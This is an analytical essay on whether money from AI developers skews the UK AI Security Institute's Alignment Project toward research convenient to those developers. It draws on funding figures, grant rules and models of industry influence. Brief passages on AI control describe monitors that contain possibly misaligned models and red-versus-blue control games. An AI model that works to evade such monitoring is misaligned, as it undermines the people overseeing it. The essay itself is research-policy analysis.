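# Does developer funding bias public AI alignment programmes toward research that suits the developers?

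## The question and what would count as bias

The Alignment Project is an international fund for research on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend and stay under human oversight. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in the British government, runs it. Public bodies and charities supply part of the money and computing. The rest comes from investors and technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which train some of the most capable AI models.

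Companies that train such models (developers, or labs) can easily adopt some alignment research, because it gives them a tool or a training method to add to the models they already sell. Other research, if it succeeded and people acted on it, would require them to slow down, stop at some level of capability, or build a different kind of system. Co-funding is money, computing or model access that a developer gives to a public body's research programme. The worry is that a co-funded programme might pay for more of the convenient work, and less of the inconvenient work, than it otherwise would.

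### The fund and its backers

The British government launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. The project offered researchers grants of up to £1 million, a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and venture capital for work with commercial prospects, according to the government's press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, a news report from the same week, named Anthropic as a second source of computing.

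In February 2026 the fund grew to £27 million. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the whole fund and nearly half of the £12 million in new money. The government gave no figure for Microsoft or Anthropic in either release, so outsiders cannot work out the developers' combined share.

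| | Backers from July 2025 | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies and research institutes | AISI, Canadian AI Safety Institute, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Technology companies | Anthropic, AWS | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Philanthropies and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

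The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the first 60 awards at the same time. It had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, and the winners came from eight countries. AISI and the government both promised a second round for summer 2026.

That round has not opened. By August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had posted a notice on *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. AISI gave no reason in the notice. Meanwhile, several people who had run the fund had left. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and members of its alignment team announced in June 2026 that they were founding Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research with an emphasis on theory. Resolution has since received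 a $160M grant from Coefficient Giving, which is larger than the whole Alignment Project (Resolution, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*).

Newer government announcements have not revived the fund. In October 2026 the government allotted £120 million to AISI for testing, research and technical standards, and the breakdown in EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) includes no new alignment round. But co-funding is growing. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes a new body for defence against biological threats, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic in credits, model access and technical support. The lab does not work on alignment, but the developers could contribute twice as much to it as the government.

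### The kinds of research in dispute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built the Alignment Project around two questions, which its *Our priority research areas* sets out. The first is how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they attempt them. Researchers call this *AI control*, and it typically involves monitoring what a model does and restricting what it can access. The second is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions, which is alignment in the narrower sense.

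Two other research fields come up often. *Interpretability* is the study of a model's internal computations to find out what the model represents and why it produces a given output. *Scalable oversight* is the search for ways to supervise AI systems when their work is too hard, or there is too much of it, for people to check unaided. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a less capable judge decides between them.

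The remaining terms describe ways of restricting or replacing the models themselves:

- A *pause* is a halt, for a set time or until some condition is met, to the training or release of more capable models.
- A *capability limit* is an agreed or legal ceiling on how capable a model may be, or on the computing that goes into training it.
- An *alternative architecture* is a way of building AI that differs in design from today's general-purpose models and agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and that its designers choose for safety.

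A research fund cannot award a grant for a pause, because a pause is a policy. But it can pay for the work that one would need, such as methods for detecting secret training runs or a measurable condition for ending the pause. It can also pay for ways to measure capabilities, which capability limits depend on. People in the field already discuss such policies. When Reed (2026) interviewed Irving for the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June, they discussed whether governments should slow AI development while researchers work out which methods to trust.

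### A test for lab-compatible research

Judging whether a portfolio leans towards the developers requires a way of sorting projects that two readers could apply with roughly the same result. The test used here is whether a developer could adopt a project's findings, if the project succeeds, without delaying, capping or replacing its current line of models.

If the answer is yes, the project is *lab-compatible*. Monitors for AI control are a clear example. When AISI began its research on control, no developer had such defences in place, so its researchers had to simulate them in games between an attacking and a defending team. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both since deployed such monitors. The monitors take computing time, but expense alone does not make a project incompatible. The test is whether developers could adopt the idea, so it does not matter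 that they had not yet done so when the research began.

Where the answer is no, the project is *incompatible*. Research on verifying a pause belongs here, and so do many alternative architectures. The Alignment Project funded one of these, Scientist AI, from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Scientist AI has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency, or tendency to pursue its own goals, as possible. A company whose products are agents would have to replace them to switch to such a system. But it could also add the checker to an existing agent as a safeguard, and the same research would then be compatible. Anyone classifying such a project has to state which use they mean.

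Much of the theory fits neither class, because nobody yet knows what it would require developers to do. This third class is *undecided*. For example, Resolution hopes to prove that debate and similar training methods reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough training time and data and certain assumptions about the training process. No such guarantee exists for neural networks, which all current frontier models use. A developer could adjust its training and carry on if the assumptions turn out to be easy to meet, but the same theorem would be an argument for stopping if they rule out current training methods. Projects that look for flaws in existing methods are often undecided too, because a flaw may require a patch or a halt, and the proposal seldom settles which.

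The result of any count of projects can depend on how the undecided class is treated. A critic who adds it to the compatible class can conclude that industry has captured the fund, while a defender can reach the opposite conclusion by treating theory as independent work. An honest analyst has to report the undecided class separately or show that the conclusion holds however those projects are classified.

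### Why compatibility is no fault in itself

"Lab-compatible" research is not necessarily compromised. Developers train the models, so a safety method that none of them can adopt may protect nobody. Resolution, which is not hostile to theory, acknowledges that no existing nonprofit working on theoretical alignment has yet affected how developers build frontier models. Control monitors have affected this, so a public fund that had paid only for control research could at least point to something in use.

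This argument has two limits. First, a law or treaty can impose measures that no developer would choose, so research on a pause or a capability limit could protect people without any developer's consent. Second, a public fund could duplicate safety work that suits developers, on which they already spend heavily. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving argued that this work falls "within a fairly narrow space of available strategies", partly because certain research is easiest to do inside a company and partly because of groupthink. He thought it far from clear that these strategies would be enough. If he is right, a public fund adds most by supporting research that developers are not already doing.

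OpenAI has made much the same case for its own grant. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company wrote that it wanted to support ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization’s roadmap" and research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working. This is a statement of intent from an interested party, but outsiders can hold the fund to it. It also means that a charge of bias has to concern the overall mix of funded projects, since the presence of some that are compatible with OpenAI's roadmap proves nothing about bias.

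### Agenda bias and outcome bias

A funder can affect research in two ways that require different evidence. *Outcome bias* occurs when funding affects what studies of a given question conclude. Suppose several teams test the same monitor, and the teams with developer money report that it catches more bad behaviour than the others do. A reader can compare the studies' methods and results and ask for a replication.

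*Agenda bias* is bias in which questions get studied. Every study in a programme may be careful, honest and correct even though none examines whether a capability limit could work. Checking the papers for faults would not reveal this bias, because the evidence is the projects that were never done. The usual protections for research integrity (disclosure of funding, publication of data, freedom to publish unwelcome results) help against outcome bias but do very little against agenda bias.

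The main accusation against co-funded alignment programmes is agenda bias, meaning that developers influence what researchers work on. Evidence of agenda bias does not establish bias in the researchers' conclusions, or vice versa, because a developer might influence one and not the other.

### The counterfactual portfolio

A claim of agenda bias compares the projects a programme funded with the *counterfactual portfolio*, the projects it would have funded without the developers. Nobody can observe that portfolio, and little can be inferred about it from a list of funded projects alone. If 50 of 60 funded projects suited the developers, that could reflect the developers' influence, the state of the field, or the preferences of the civil servants who wrote the call for proposals.

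The absence of research on pausing could also reflect the politics of the government in charge. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at the Royal United Services Institute, UK Technology Secretary Kendall (2026) rejected a pause as "a double betrayal" of British talent and British interests (reported in Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*). A fund under that minister might have avoided research on pausing even without company money. In that case, the counterfactual portfolio would lack such research too, and its absence from the real one would not be evidence of developer influence.

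"Without the developers" also needs defining, because the public backers might have made up the missing money or the fund might simply have been smaller. OpenAI says its grant did not influence the selection process and only allowed AISI to fund more proposals that had already passed review. If so, without OpenAI's £5.6 million the portfolio would be the same list minus about twelve projects, at an average of £450,000 each (£27 million over 60 awards). The grant could still change the mix. For example, if 24 of the other 48 projects were lab-compatible and all twelve additions were too, the compatible share would rise from 50 to 60 per cent, even though no incompatible project had lost its place.

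OpenAI's money arrived after the applications, so it could hardly have affected what researchers proposed unless they expected it. Anthropic and AWS were public backers from the day of the launch, so applicants could consider this when deciding whether to apply and what to propose. This is *self-selection*, and OpenAI's assurance about its own grant does not cover it.

Since the counterfactual portfolio is out of reach, three comparisons have to stand in for it.

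One test for bias is to compare the topics funded before and after developers joined. AISI opened the Challenge Fund in March 2025, months before the Alignment Project. The fund was worth £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, and its four priority areas included control and alignment, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*. AISI's description of it names no developer as a funder. A shift in topics between the two funds would hint at bias, but the Challenge Fund capped grants at £200,000, a fifth of the Alignment Project's maximum, and larger grants attract different projects. A second round of the Alignment Project, with OpenAI and Microsoft on board from the start, would have been a closer comparison.

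**Programmes with and without developers.** This comparison avoids the problem of a field that changes over time, but the funds have different purposes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* also lists the Systemic Safety Grants, whose named funders again include no developer. Those 20 projects concern risks to infrastructure and society at large, so we would expect a different mix of topics even if developer funding had no effect. The best match would be a fund with the same remit, under the same government, that differed only in the source of its money.

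If incompatible proposals made up a larger share of the 800 applications than of the 60 awards, the selection process worked against them, though the reason may have been their quality. AISI cut the field to 101 at the first stage, so comparing those 101 with the 60 awards would miss most of the selection. A full comparison would also need the proposals rejected at the first stage, and even that would leave out researchers who saw the list of backers and never applied.

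## How a co-funder could shift an agenda: models and a worked example

A grant programme involves many decisions besides the choice of winners, and a developer that pays for part of it could affect most of them. Some of these effects would show up in the public body's files, but others would leave almost no evidence.

### Where influence could enter

A co-funder's first chance to shift the agenda comes when officials set the scope of the call. They decide which questions count as alignment research, and a backer that joins before they publish the call can comment on the draft. The Alignment Project's two questions, on containing dangerous AI systems and designing safe ones, both presuppose that someone will keep building such systems, so anyone proposing to study how to verify a pause would have to show that the work fits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could easily have chosen those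 questions without a developer's influence. To find out whether it did, an investigator would need dated drafts of the call and each backer's comments on them. AISI does keep such a history for smaller matters. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (AISI, 2025) includes a table of versions, with the date on which staff added questions from a webinar.

Researchers may also self-select by dropping a topic they think a developer would dislike, rewording it or applying elsewhere. At least one person at the webinar asked whether publications would need approval given the "multiple funders in the background". Researchers who stay away leave no application to examine, so finding them would take a survey or a comparison with applications to a similar call that had different backers. Rewording is easier to trace. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application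 Guidance*, shortlisted applicants had four weeks to refine their proposals with a research sponsor. AISI should therefore hold an early and a late version of up to 101 proposals, and a reader could check whether they drifted towards lab-compatible aims. But the sponsors work for AISI, so any drift might reflect its preferences rather than the developers'.

Developers can influence scoring by reviewing proposals themselves or by shaping the criteria that other reviewers apply. The guidance allows both, since each funder may score applications by its own criteria and first-stage reviewers consider how the research fits "industry or regulatory needs". The best evidence would be two sets of scores for the same proposals, one from developers and one from independent reviewers. If the developers gave lower scores than the independent reviewers only to incompatible proposals, quality would be a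 poor explanation for the difference. A slanted criterion is harder to detect because every reviewer applies it.

Advisers can influence a research agenda without seeing any proposals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says its expert advisers "will guide the direction and research focus" of the project. The seven it lists include Sydney Levine, a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind whose appointment AISI marked as still to be confirmed, and Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero works on an alternative architecture. Their affiliations do not show what they advised, so an investigator would need meeting minutes, declarations of interest and a record of who proposed each adviser.

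Credits for cloud computing or commercial models lower the cost of experiments on today's systems, but they do little for a legal scholar or a mathematician. A developer can therefore shift the field towards such experiments without rejecting any applicant. Evidence of this would lie in records of who asked for access, who received it and who later lost it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter arrangement in social media research. Meta worked with outside academics on studies of its platforms, but every experimental design needed its approval. The project's independent rapporteur called this "independence by permission".

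A funder's right to approve or delay papers mainly creates a risk of outcome bias. But researchers who expect trouble over a paper may also pick a different topic, and terms for using data can have the same effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report, for example, that X told some researchers to delete all the data they held or pay $42,000 a month. An investigator could check grant contracts for rights to approve or delay papers, check correspondence for signs that funders used them, and look for funded projects that never led to a publication.

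The last channel is the hope of a later job or grant. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) lists job offers and consulting among the ways industry can skew research, and criticises the sponsorship of machine-learning conferences. This channel needs no explicit promise, since alignment researchers already know which companies hire in their field. Later employment would be visible, but developers recruit many alignment researchers anyway, so grant recipients have to be compared with similar researchers who received no grant. Disclosures are an unreliable guide to who has received funding. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who received its awards or fellowships, yet Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company's funding.

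### Selection among honest researchers

Most of these channels would work even if every scientist involved were honest. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) develops this point with a case from medicine and a simulation.

Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick measure. When Winkle identified potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth's views did not change after he took industry money, but he rose to prominence, and the quick measure became standard even among researchers without industry funding. A large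 trial later showed that the drugs increased the risk of death, and by one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner identify three conditions behind this outcome: researchers begin with diverse views, the community rewards merit, and industry can choose whom to fund. Their model has 20 researchers and two options. In the drug case, option A is no treatment, which succeeds half the time, and option B is the drug, which succeeds 45 per cent of the time. Each researcher tests whichever option they believe is better, sees colleagues' results, and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Researchers use different methods, and some methods make the drug look more successful than others do. The company funds anyone whose method raises the drug's apparent success rate by more than a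 set margin. If the margin is three percentage points, the cut-off is 48 per cent.

Researchers start with between 50 and 100 trials per round, and company money adds more. From time to time someone leaves, and a newcomer inherits the method of an existing researcher. The probability of inheriting a given researcher's method is:

that researcher's trials ÷ all trials by the researchers the newcomer could learn from

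Funding therefore gives researchers more pupils as well as more data. Suppose a newcomer can learn from 20 researchers who each run 75 trials, and the company funds five of them. Without the money, those five would train 25 per cent of newcomers. With 20 extra trials each, they would train about 30 per cent, and with 100 extra trials each, about 44 per cent.

In the simulations, even modest funding made the community less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts made this worse. The company had no such effect when all researchers used the same method, because it could not select researchers by method.

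Adding public money did not necessarily improve the outcome in Holman and Bruner's model. They added an agency that funded any researcher who ran more than 75 trials. Half of the researchers would pass that threshold at their starting productivity, but 90 per cent would pass it with 20 extra company-funded trials. The agency therefore reinforced the company's choices, and it improved the outcome only when it ignored company-funded trials in judging who qualified. Any co-funded programme that rewards past output could have the same problem. AISI's reviewers, for example, consider a team's track record, so earlier industry support could help a team win a public grant even if no developer scored its proposal.

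Only half of this mechanism applies to the choice of topics. The researchers in the model all study one question, and the harm is that they reach the wrong answer, whereas a missing research topic produces no wrong answer. The part about inheritance carries over well, because people whose topics attract money can publish more and train more students, who may then take up the same topics. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) already applies a selection model to types of project, with some labs inclined towards risky work and others towards conservative work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues include topic choices among the traits for which industry may select researchers, and *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports topical bias in research associated with industry.

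The model assumes that the company knows in advance how favourable each researcher's method will be, which no real funder knows. The assumption is more plausible for topics, because a proposal's title usually makes its topic clear. But this kind of selection is slow. In the simulation, somebody leaves about once every 50 rounds, and the Alignment Project has made awards only once, so any effect on who trains the next generation would hardly be visible yet.

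### Selective sharing of results

A company can also influence scientists' audience without influencing the scientists themselves. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) bases its model of this on the tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent a pamphlet of favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers.

Scientists again compare two options, but this time B is slightly better than A. Policymakers run no tests. They initially doubt B, and they hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees every result and passes on only those that favour A. In a second version, the propagandist runs the same kind of studies as the scientists and publishes only those that favour A. Nobody fabricates data in either version. Even so, in many simulations the scientists converged on the correct view that B is better, while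 the policymakers became almost certain that A is.

In each round, the scientists' evidence multiplies a policymaker's confidence in B by a factor that averages more than one, and the propagandist's evidence multiplies it by a factor below one. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Small studies favour the propagandist because they are more likely to give misleading results by chance. If B succeeds 55 per cent of the time, about 26 per cent of ten-trial studies will show fewer than five successes, but fewer than one in 1,000 studies with 1,000 trials will show fewer than 500. A propagandist with a fixed budget therefore does best to spend it on many studies, each as small as possible. Adding scientists can make selective sharing more effective if each policymaker still listens to the same number of them, because the propagandist then has more misleading results to choose from.

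This is a model of outcome bias, and it applies only to questions that people have already studied. A developer could use the strategy by publicising only the tests in which its monitor did well, but the strategy wouldn't work for research into verifying a capability limit if no such research existed. There might be an indirect effect on topics if officials heard mostly about successes with lab-compatible methods and wrote the next funding call around them. That effect would have to be added to the model, in which policymakers have no influence on what scientists do.

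### Who controls the choice of project

Of the three models, the closest to agenda bias comes from economics. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) asks when research should take place in universities and when in firms. In the model, an idea has to pass through several stages before it becomes a product. At each stage, scientists can follow a practical strategy that may advance the idea or an alternative that they may find more interesting. A university lets them choose, while a firm tells them what to do but has to pay them for giving up that freedom.

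Let *R* be the wage that scientists could earn elsewhere, α the probability that they prefer the practical strategy, and *z* the cost to them of working against their preference. If *p* is the chance that a team following the practical strategy completes the stage, the two employers compare as follows:

| | Wage per scientist | Chance of completing the stage |
|---|---|---|
| University | *R* | α*p* |
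| Firm | *R* + (1 − α)*z* | *p* |

The firm can keep scientists focused on the research it chooses, but it has to pay them more. To support the wage assumption, Aghion and colleagues cite a study of biologists with several job offers, in which positions that allowed more scientific freedom paid substantially less.

Whether a firm's focus is worth its higher wages depends on how far the idea is from the market. Suppose a drug will be worth $10 billion after ten successful stages. At the last stage, wages are small compared with the drug's value, so the firm's focus is worth paying for. At the first stage, the chance of completing the other nine might be one in a thousand, so success is worth only about $10 million. A university that pays its scientists $100,000 each may then do better than a firm that pays $200,000, even if some of the university's scientists choose to work on something else.

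The model applies most directly to the choice of topics when one idea leads to two projects, an applied one that is two stages from a payoff and a more basic one that is five stages away. The basic project may be the more valuable one at university wages but still lose money at the firm's wages. If so, a firm that owns the idea will assign everyone to the applied project, even if the firm isn't hostile to the basic work and its scientists aren't biased. Academics with access to the same idea would tend to make some progress on both projects.

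A public programme differs from the model in two ways. First, a co-funder is not an employer, so the prediction holds only to the extent that developers control which projects go ahead, for example through the scope of the call or the scoring of proposals. If academics keep that control, the model gives a reason to welcome developer money, because it pays for early-stage work where that work is cheapest. Second, the firm in the model avoids the basic project only because it is too expensive. A developer might refuse to fund research that made a pause practical at any wage, because a pause could reduce its revenue. The model therefore helps to explain why a developer might neglect long-range theory, but it leaves out the strongest motive for avoiding research on pauses.

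### A hypothetical fund of 60 projects

None of the three models estimates the size of the effect in a single round of grants. A hypothetical example based on the Alignment Project gives a sense of scale. The total budget, OpenAI's grant and the number of awards are real, and the number of applications is rounded to 800. The mix of projects and the number of deterred applicants are invented.

OpenAI's grant would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects. If 36 of the other 48 (75 per cent) are lab-compatible, the overall share would fall to 70 per cent if half of OpenAI's 12 were compatible and rise to 80 per cent if all were. Even if all 12 were compatible, that would be only three more than the nine needed to keep the share at 75 per cent.

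Deterring applicants could have a larger effect. Suppose that 160 of 800 applicants would propose incompatible work and that every application has the same 7.5 per cent chance of success. Incompatible projects would then receive 12 of the 60 awards on average. If the wording of the call deters half of those who would propose them, the remaining 80 compete in a pool of 720 and would receive 6.7 awards on average. If the other 80 apply with compatible proposals instead, the average falls to six.

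| Hypothetical case | Incompatible applications | Success rate, incompatible | Success rate, all others | Expected incompatible awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deterrence, neutral reviewers | 160 of 800 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12 |
| 80 researchers stay away, neutral reviewers | 80 of 720 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 6.7 |
| 80 researchers switch topic, neutral reviewers | 80 of 800 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 6 |
| No deterrence, biased reviewers | 160 of 800 | 4.2% | 8.3% | 6.7 |

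Deterring half of the applicants has the same effect on awards as having reviewers halve the odds of incompatible proposals. An auditor with access to the applications could detect the reviewers' bias from the unequal success rates, but would find nothing wrong in either case of deterrence.

A low count could also arise by chance. If nobody were deterred and AISI drew the 60 winners by lot, incompatible projects would receive seven or fewer awards about 6 per cent of the time. A low count in one round would therefore be weak evidence of deterrence at best, even if outsiders knew how many researchers had wanted to propose such work. Nobody knows that number for the Alignment Project. If a call deterred five people instead of 80, it would have almost no effect.

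### How developer money could widen the field

Co-funding can also shift an agenda in the opposite direction. A developer has little reason to pay outsiders for work that its own staff can do better, with more computing and closer access to its models. It may prefer to fund outside research that it would not do itself. OpenAI gave this reason for its grant. The economic model supports this, because in it a company that wants distant, speculative work done has good reason to leave it to academics and let them choose their methods.

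Other fields provide some evidence for such an effect. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a finding by Gulbrandsen and Smeby (2005) that academics with industry funding publish more and that the money lets them take up more novel topics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who are critical of industry influence, do not want to separate companies and universities completely, because collaboration can give researchers data they could not otherwise get and help turn findings into products and policies.

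But the work a developer would not do itself includes both a theorem about debate that it would be glad to see proved and a method for detecting secret training runs, which governments could use to enforce a pause on that developer. Money given to support the first kind of project could greatly widen the range of alignment theory without funding any of the second kind. To show that co-funding had widened the field to include the second kind, a defender would need examples of such projects that received awards only because of the extra money.

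Such projects could exist even while their share of the portfolio fell. Suppose that six of the first 48 projects are incompatible, and that the developer's money funds 12 more, one of which is also incompatible. The number rises from six to seven, while the share falls from 12.5 to 11.7 per cent. The seventh project is a gain for someone who wants a working method of verifying a pause, but the falling share matters more to someone worried about which topics the next generation of researchers will learn. This is because newcomers in Holman and Bruner's model learn from established researchers in proportion to their output.

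## What the Alignment Project's published rules give its funders

The Alignment Project's rules allowed its backers to score applications by their own criteria, and did not settle how much say backers would have over publication. AISI set out the rules in its application guidance and a list of clarification questions, and described the research it wanted in a separate agenda. Readers can work out from these documents what a developer could have done at each step of the first round, and which steps came too early for OpenAI to take part.

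### From expression of interest to award

Under the UK AI Security Institute's application guidance, applicants began with a short form called an expression of interest. They had up to 500 words to explain a problem and how they would solve it, another 500 for outputs and timing, and 200 for the budget. They also had to list their most relevant earlier work and choose the priority area that best fitted the proposal.

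AISI checked that applicants were eligible and sent their forms to research sponsors, the AISI staff who would later advise the shortlisted teams. The sponsors judged each proposal on five criteria, all of which it had to meet: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to deliver. The timetable allowed one week for this, from 10 to 17 September 2025, although more than 800 applications had come in.

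The 101 shortlisted teams then wrote full proposals, with a sponsor's advice on scope, methods, risks and budget. According to the UK AI Security Institute's clarification questions, a separate panel assessed the proposals and made recommendations, and a selection board made the final decisions. AISI kept sponsors off the panel so that they could not advocate for teams they had helped. It did not name the panel or board members in these documents, so applicants could not tell whether any of them worked for a developer.

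AISI's own staff rejected about seven in eight applicants at the first stage. At the second stage, 60 of the 101 teams succeeded. A developer that scored only full proposals would therefore have had no part in most rejections.

### The right to score applications

The second-stage rules let each funder "review and score applications according to their own criteria". The same sentence appears in an earlier version of the guidance from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which lists Anthropic and AWS but not OpenAI among the backers, so AISI did not add it for OpenAI's benefit. In the clarification questions, AISI wrote more loosely that certain funders might apply "additional scoring methodologies", without limiting this to either stage.

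AISI did not publish the funders' criteria or a formula for combining their scores with the panel's. A low score from Anthropic might have ruled out a proposal, lowered its average score, or only meant that Anthropic would not pay for it. These possibilities differ greatly in how much they could change the portfolio.

A joint fund has an ordinary reason to include such a clause, since a charity or research council would want to check that a project met its own rules before paying for it. The backers' rules differed. Some accepted applications from companies and others did not. AISI recommended six to 24 months for Alignment Project work in general, but four to six months for projects it funded directly. Each grant agreement was between the host institution and "the funder(s)", which suggests that particular backers paid for particular projects.

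If the clause only let a developer decide where its own money went, it might have had no effect on the portfolio. Suppose the panel approves 60 projects of equal cost, 12 of them incompatible, and a developer with a fifth of the money refuses to pay for those 12. The other funders can pay for the 12 and for 36 of the rest, and the developer can fund the remaining 12, so all 60 go ahead. The refusal would change the list only if the other funders could not or would not cover the projects the developer turned down. A right to block projects would be far more powerful, because other projects would replace the 12.

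The funding partners also had a role in eligibility checks. Applicants had to give AISI and the partners the information needed for due diligence, and both AISI and the partners reserved the right to remove applications if that information was unsatisfactory. AISI described checks on legal registration, finances and fraud, which would give a developer few grounds for rejecting a proposal because it disliked the topic. But applicants also had to let the partners process the data in their forms, so a developer could have learned what outside researchers were planning even if it never scored a proposal.

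### Terms that could favour some projects

Reviewers also had to consider how the research fits "industry or regulatory needs". A project could meet this part of the actionability test without helping industry, for example by giving regulators a better way to measure capabilities. But the full sentence refers to needs that arise "in order to safely develop and/or deploy AI systems", and research that would help governments stop development does not easily fit that wording. A strict reviewer could therefore have marked down a proposal on verifying a pause, though a lenient one could have cited the relevance criterion, under which AISI welcomed "actionable insights for policymakers and practitioners".

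The terms on publication were vaguer. Asked whether funders would need to approve papers, AISI answered that any restrictions would depend on the source of the money and the type of project. It said standard reporting rules would generally apply, and companies with venture capital might face further limits to protect commercial or sensitive information. AISI also advised applicants to "clarify any requirements with the funder before disseminating results". These terms neither give developers a right of approval nor rule one out. An academic deciding whether to apply in August 2025 could not have known whether a backer would ask to see papers before publication.

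Researchers own the intellectual property they develop with a grant, but the Alignment Project receives a free, worldwide and permanent licence to use it. The licence is not exclusive, so researchers can also offer their work to others. Because the Project can sub-license the results, it could pass a new monitoring method to a developer, or a method for detecting secret training runs to a government, without a further fee. The licence makes results cheaper for anyone the Project shares them with, so its effect on developers depends on who chooses the recipients, and AISI did not specify who does.

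Venture capital has a clearer slant towards lab-compatible work. Universities and nonprofits typically received grants, while companies could receive investment in exchange for equity. Investors need a company to have customers, and developers are obvious customers for monitors and testing tools. A start-up that makes equipment for verifying a pause would have to wait for governments to agree on one. This slant would exist even if every investor were independent of the developers, so a lean towards products among funded companies would not be good evidence of influence by Anthropic or OpenAI.

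AISI also barred applicants from spending grants on lobbying, whether by their own staff or an outside firm. The ban stops a team from using public money to campaign for a pause in AI development, but not from studying how one might work. It applies equally to campaigns against regulation.

The funders kept some leverage after making an award. AISI normally paid monthly in arrears, once a team had reported on its milestones, and said the agreement's terms were typically not negotiable. If a team could not complete its project, the funders could end the grant or ask for part of the money back. Researchers who found halfway through that a different question mattered more would therefore have needed permission to pursue it. The research sponsor handled most of the contact with teams, usually through monthly calls, so AISI had the day-to-day influence.

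### Terms that leave room for independent work

Several of AISI's answers favour researchers whose work has no obvious use for developers. When one applicant asked whether proposals could come from international relations, governance and policy studies, AISI replied that non-technical applications were welcome if they fitted the Project's priorities and met the criteria. It also stated no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term results. Where applicants were unsure whether a topic was in scope, AISI encouraged them to apply and let it decide.

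AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first-stage review onwards. This would cover a sponsor reviewing a close colleague's proposal. It is less clear how it would apply to a developer scoring research that could restrict its own business, because that interest belongs to the developer and all its employees share it. AISI did not publish a definition of a conflict or say what would follow from one, such as removal from a discussion. Some programmes in other fields have used stricter firewalls.

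In the version of its agenda on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, AISI's Alignment Project team also wrote that it had "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". If so, the agenda did not simply copy what developers were already doing, although the safety community and the developers are different groups. Both groups could also underrate a topic, such as some branches of mathematics, that would not threaten a developer's plans.

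### What the agenda includes and leaves out

Both of the Project's research goals concern how to make AI systems safe, and neither covers whether, when or under what conditions anyone should build more capable systems. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists eleven priority areas under these goals, in rough order from the most theoretical to the most empirical.

| Priority area | Subject, in brief |
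|---|---|
| Information theory and cryptography | The mathematics of communication and secrecy |
| Computational complexity theory | How hard problems are to solve or check |
| Economic theory and game theory | Incentives and strategic behaviour |
| Probabilistic methods | Rare risks and reasoning under uncertainty |
| Learning theory | How training shapes behaviour in new situations |
| Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning | Testing systems that learn from rewards |
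| Cognitive science | How minds reason and make judgements |
| Interpretability | What happens inside a model |
| Benchmark design and evaluation | Tests for alignment and oversight |
| Methods for post-training and elicitation | Further training of models, and drawing out what they can do |
| AI control | Containing systems that may be misaligned |

A developer listing work to improve its current products would probably not have started with complexity theory. Results in the later areas, such as better tests, monitors and training methods, would mostly be lab-compatible. Much of the theory belongs in the undecided class, and AISI openly invited results that could be unwelcome to developers. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* includes "impossibility results" for scalable oversight among its aims, as well as guarantees. A proof that no form of oversight could work under realistic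 conditions would be a strong argument against building systems that depend on oversight.

UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* is the clearest evidence that the agenda is not limited to research that serves developers' products, because it makes Bengio's Scientist AI a priority. Scientist AI is meant to replace a common form of reinforcement learning, which pushes a model towards whichever answers earn the highest reward, with a method that samples answers in proportion to their reward. The system would then retain several explanations and report how uncertain it was about each. AISI described the approach as including "a strategically limited scope for deployment of advanced AI". If a developer tried to keep alternative architectures off the agenda, it failed in this case.

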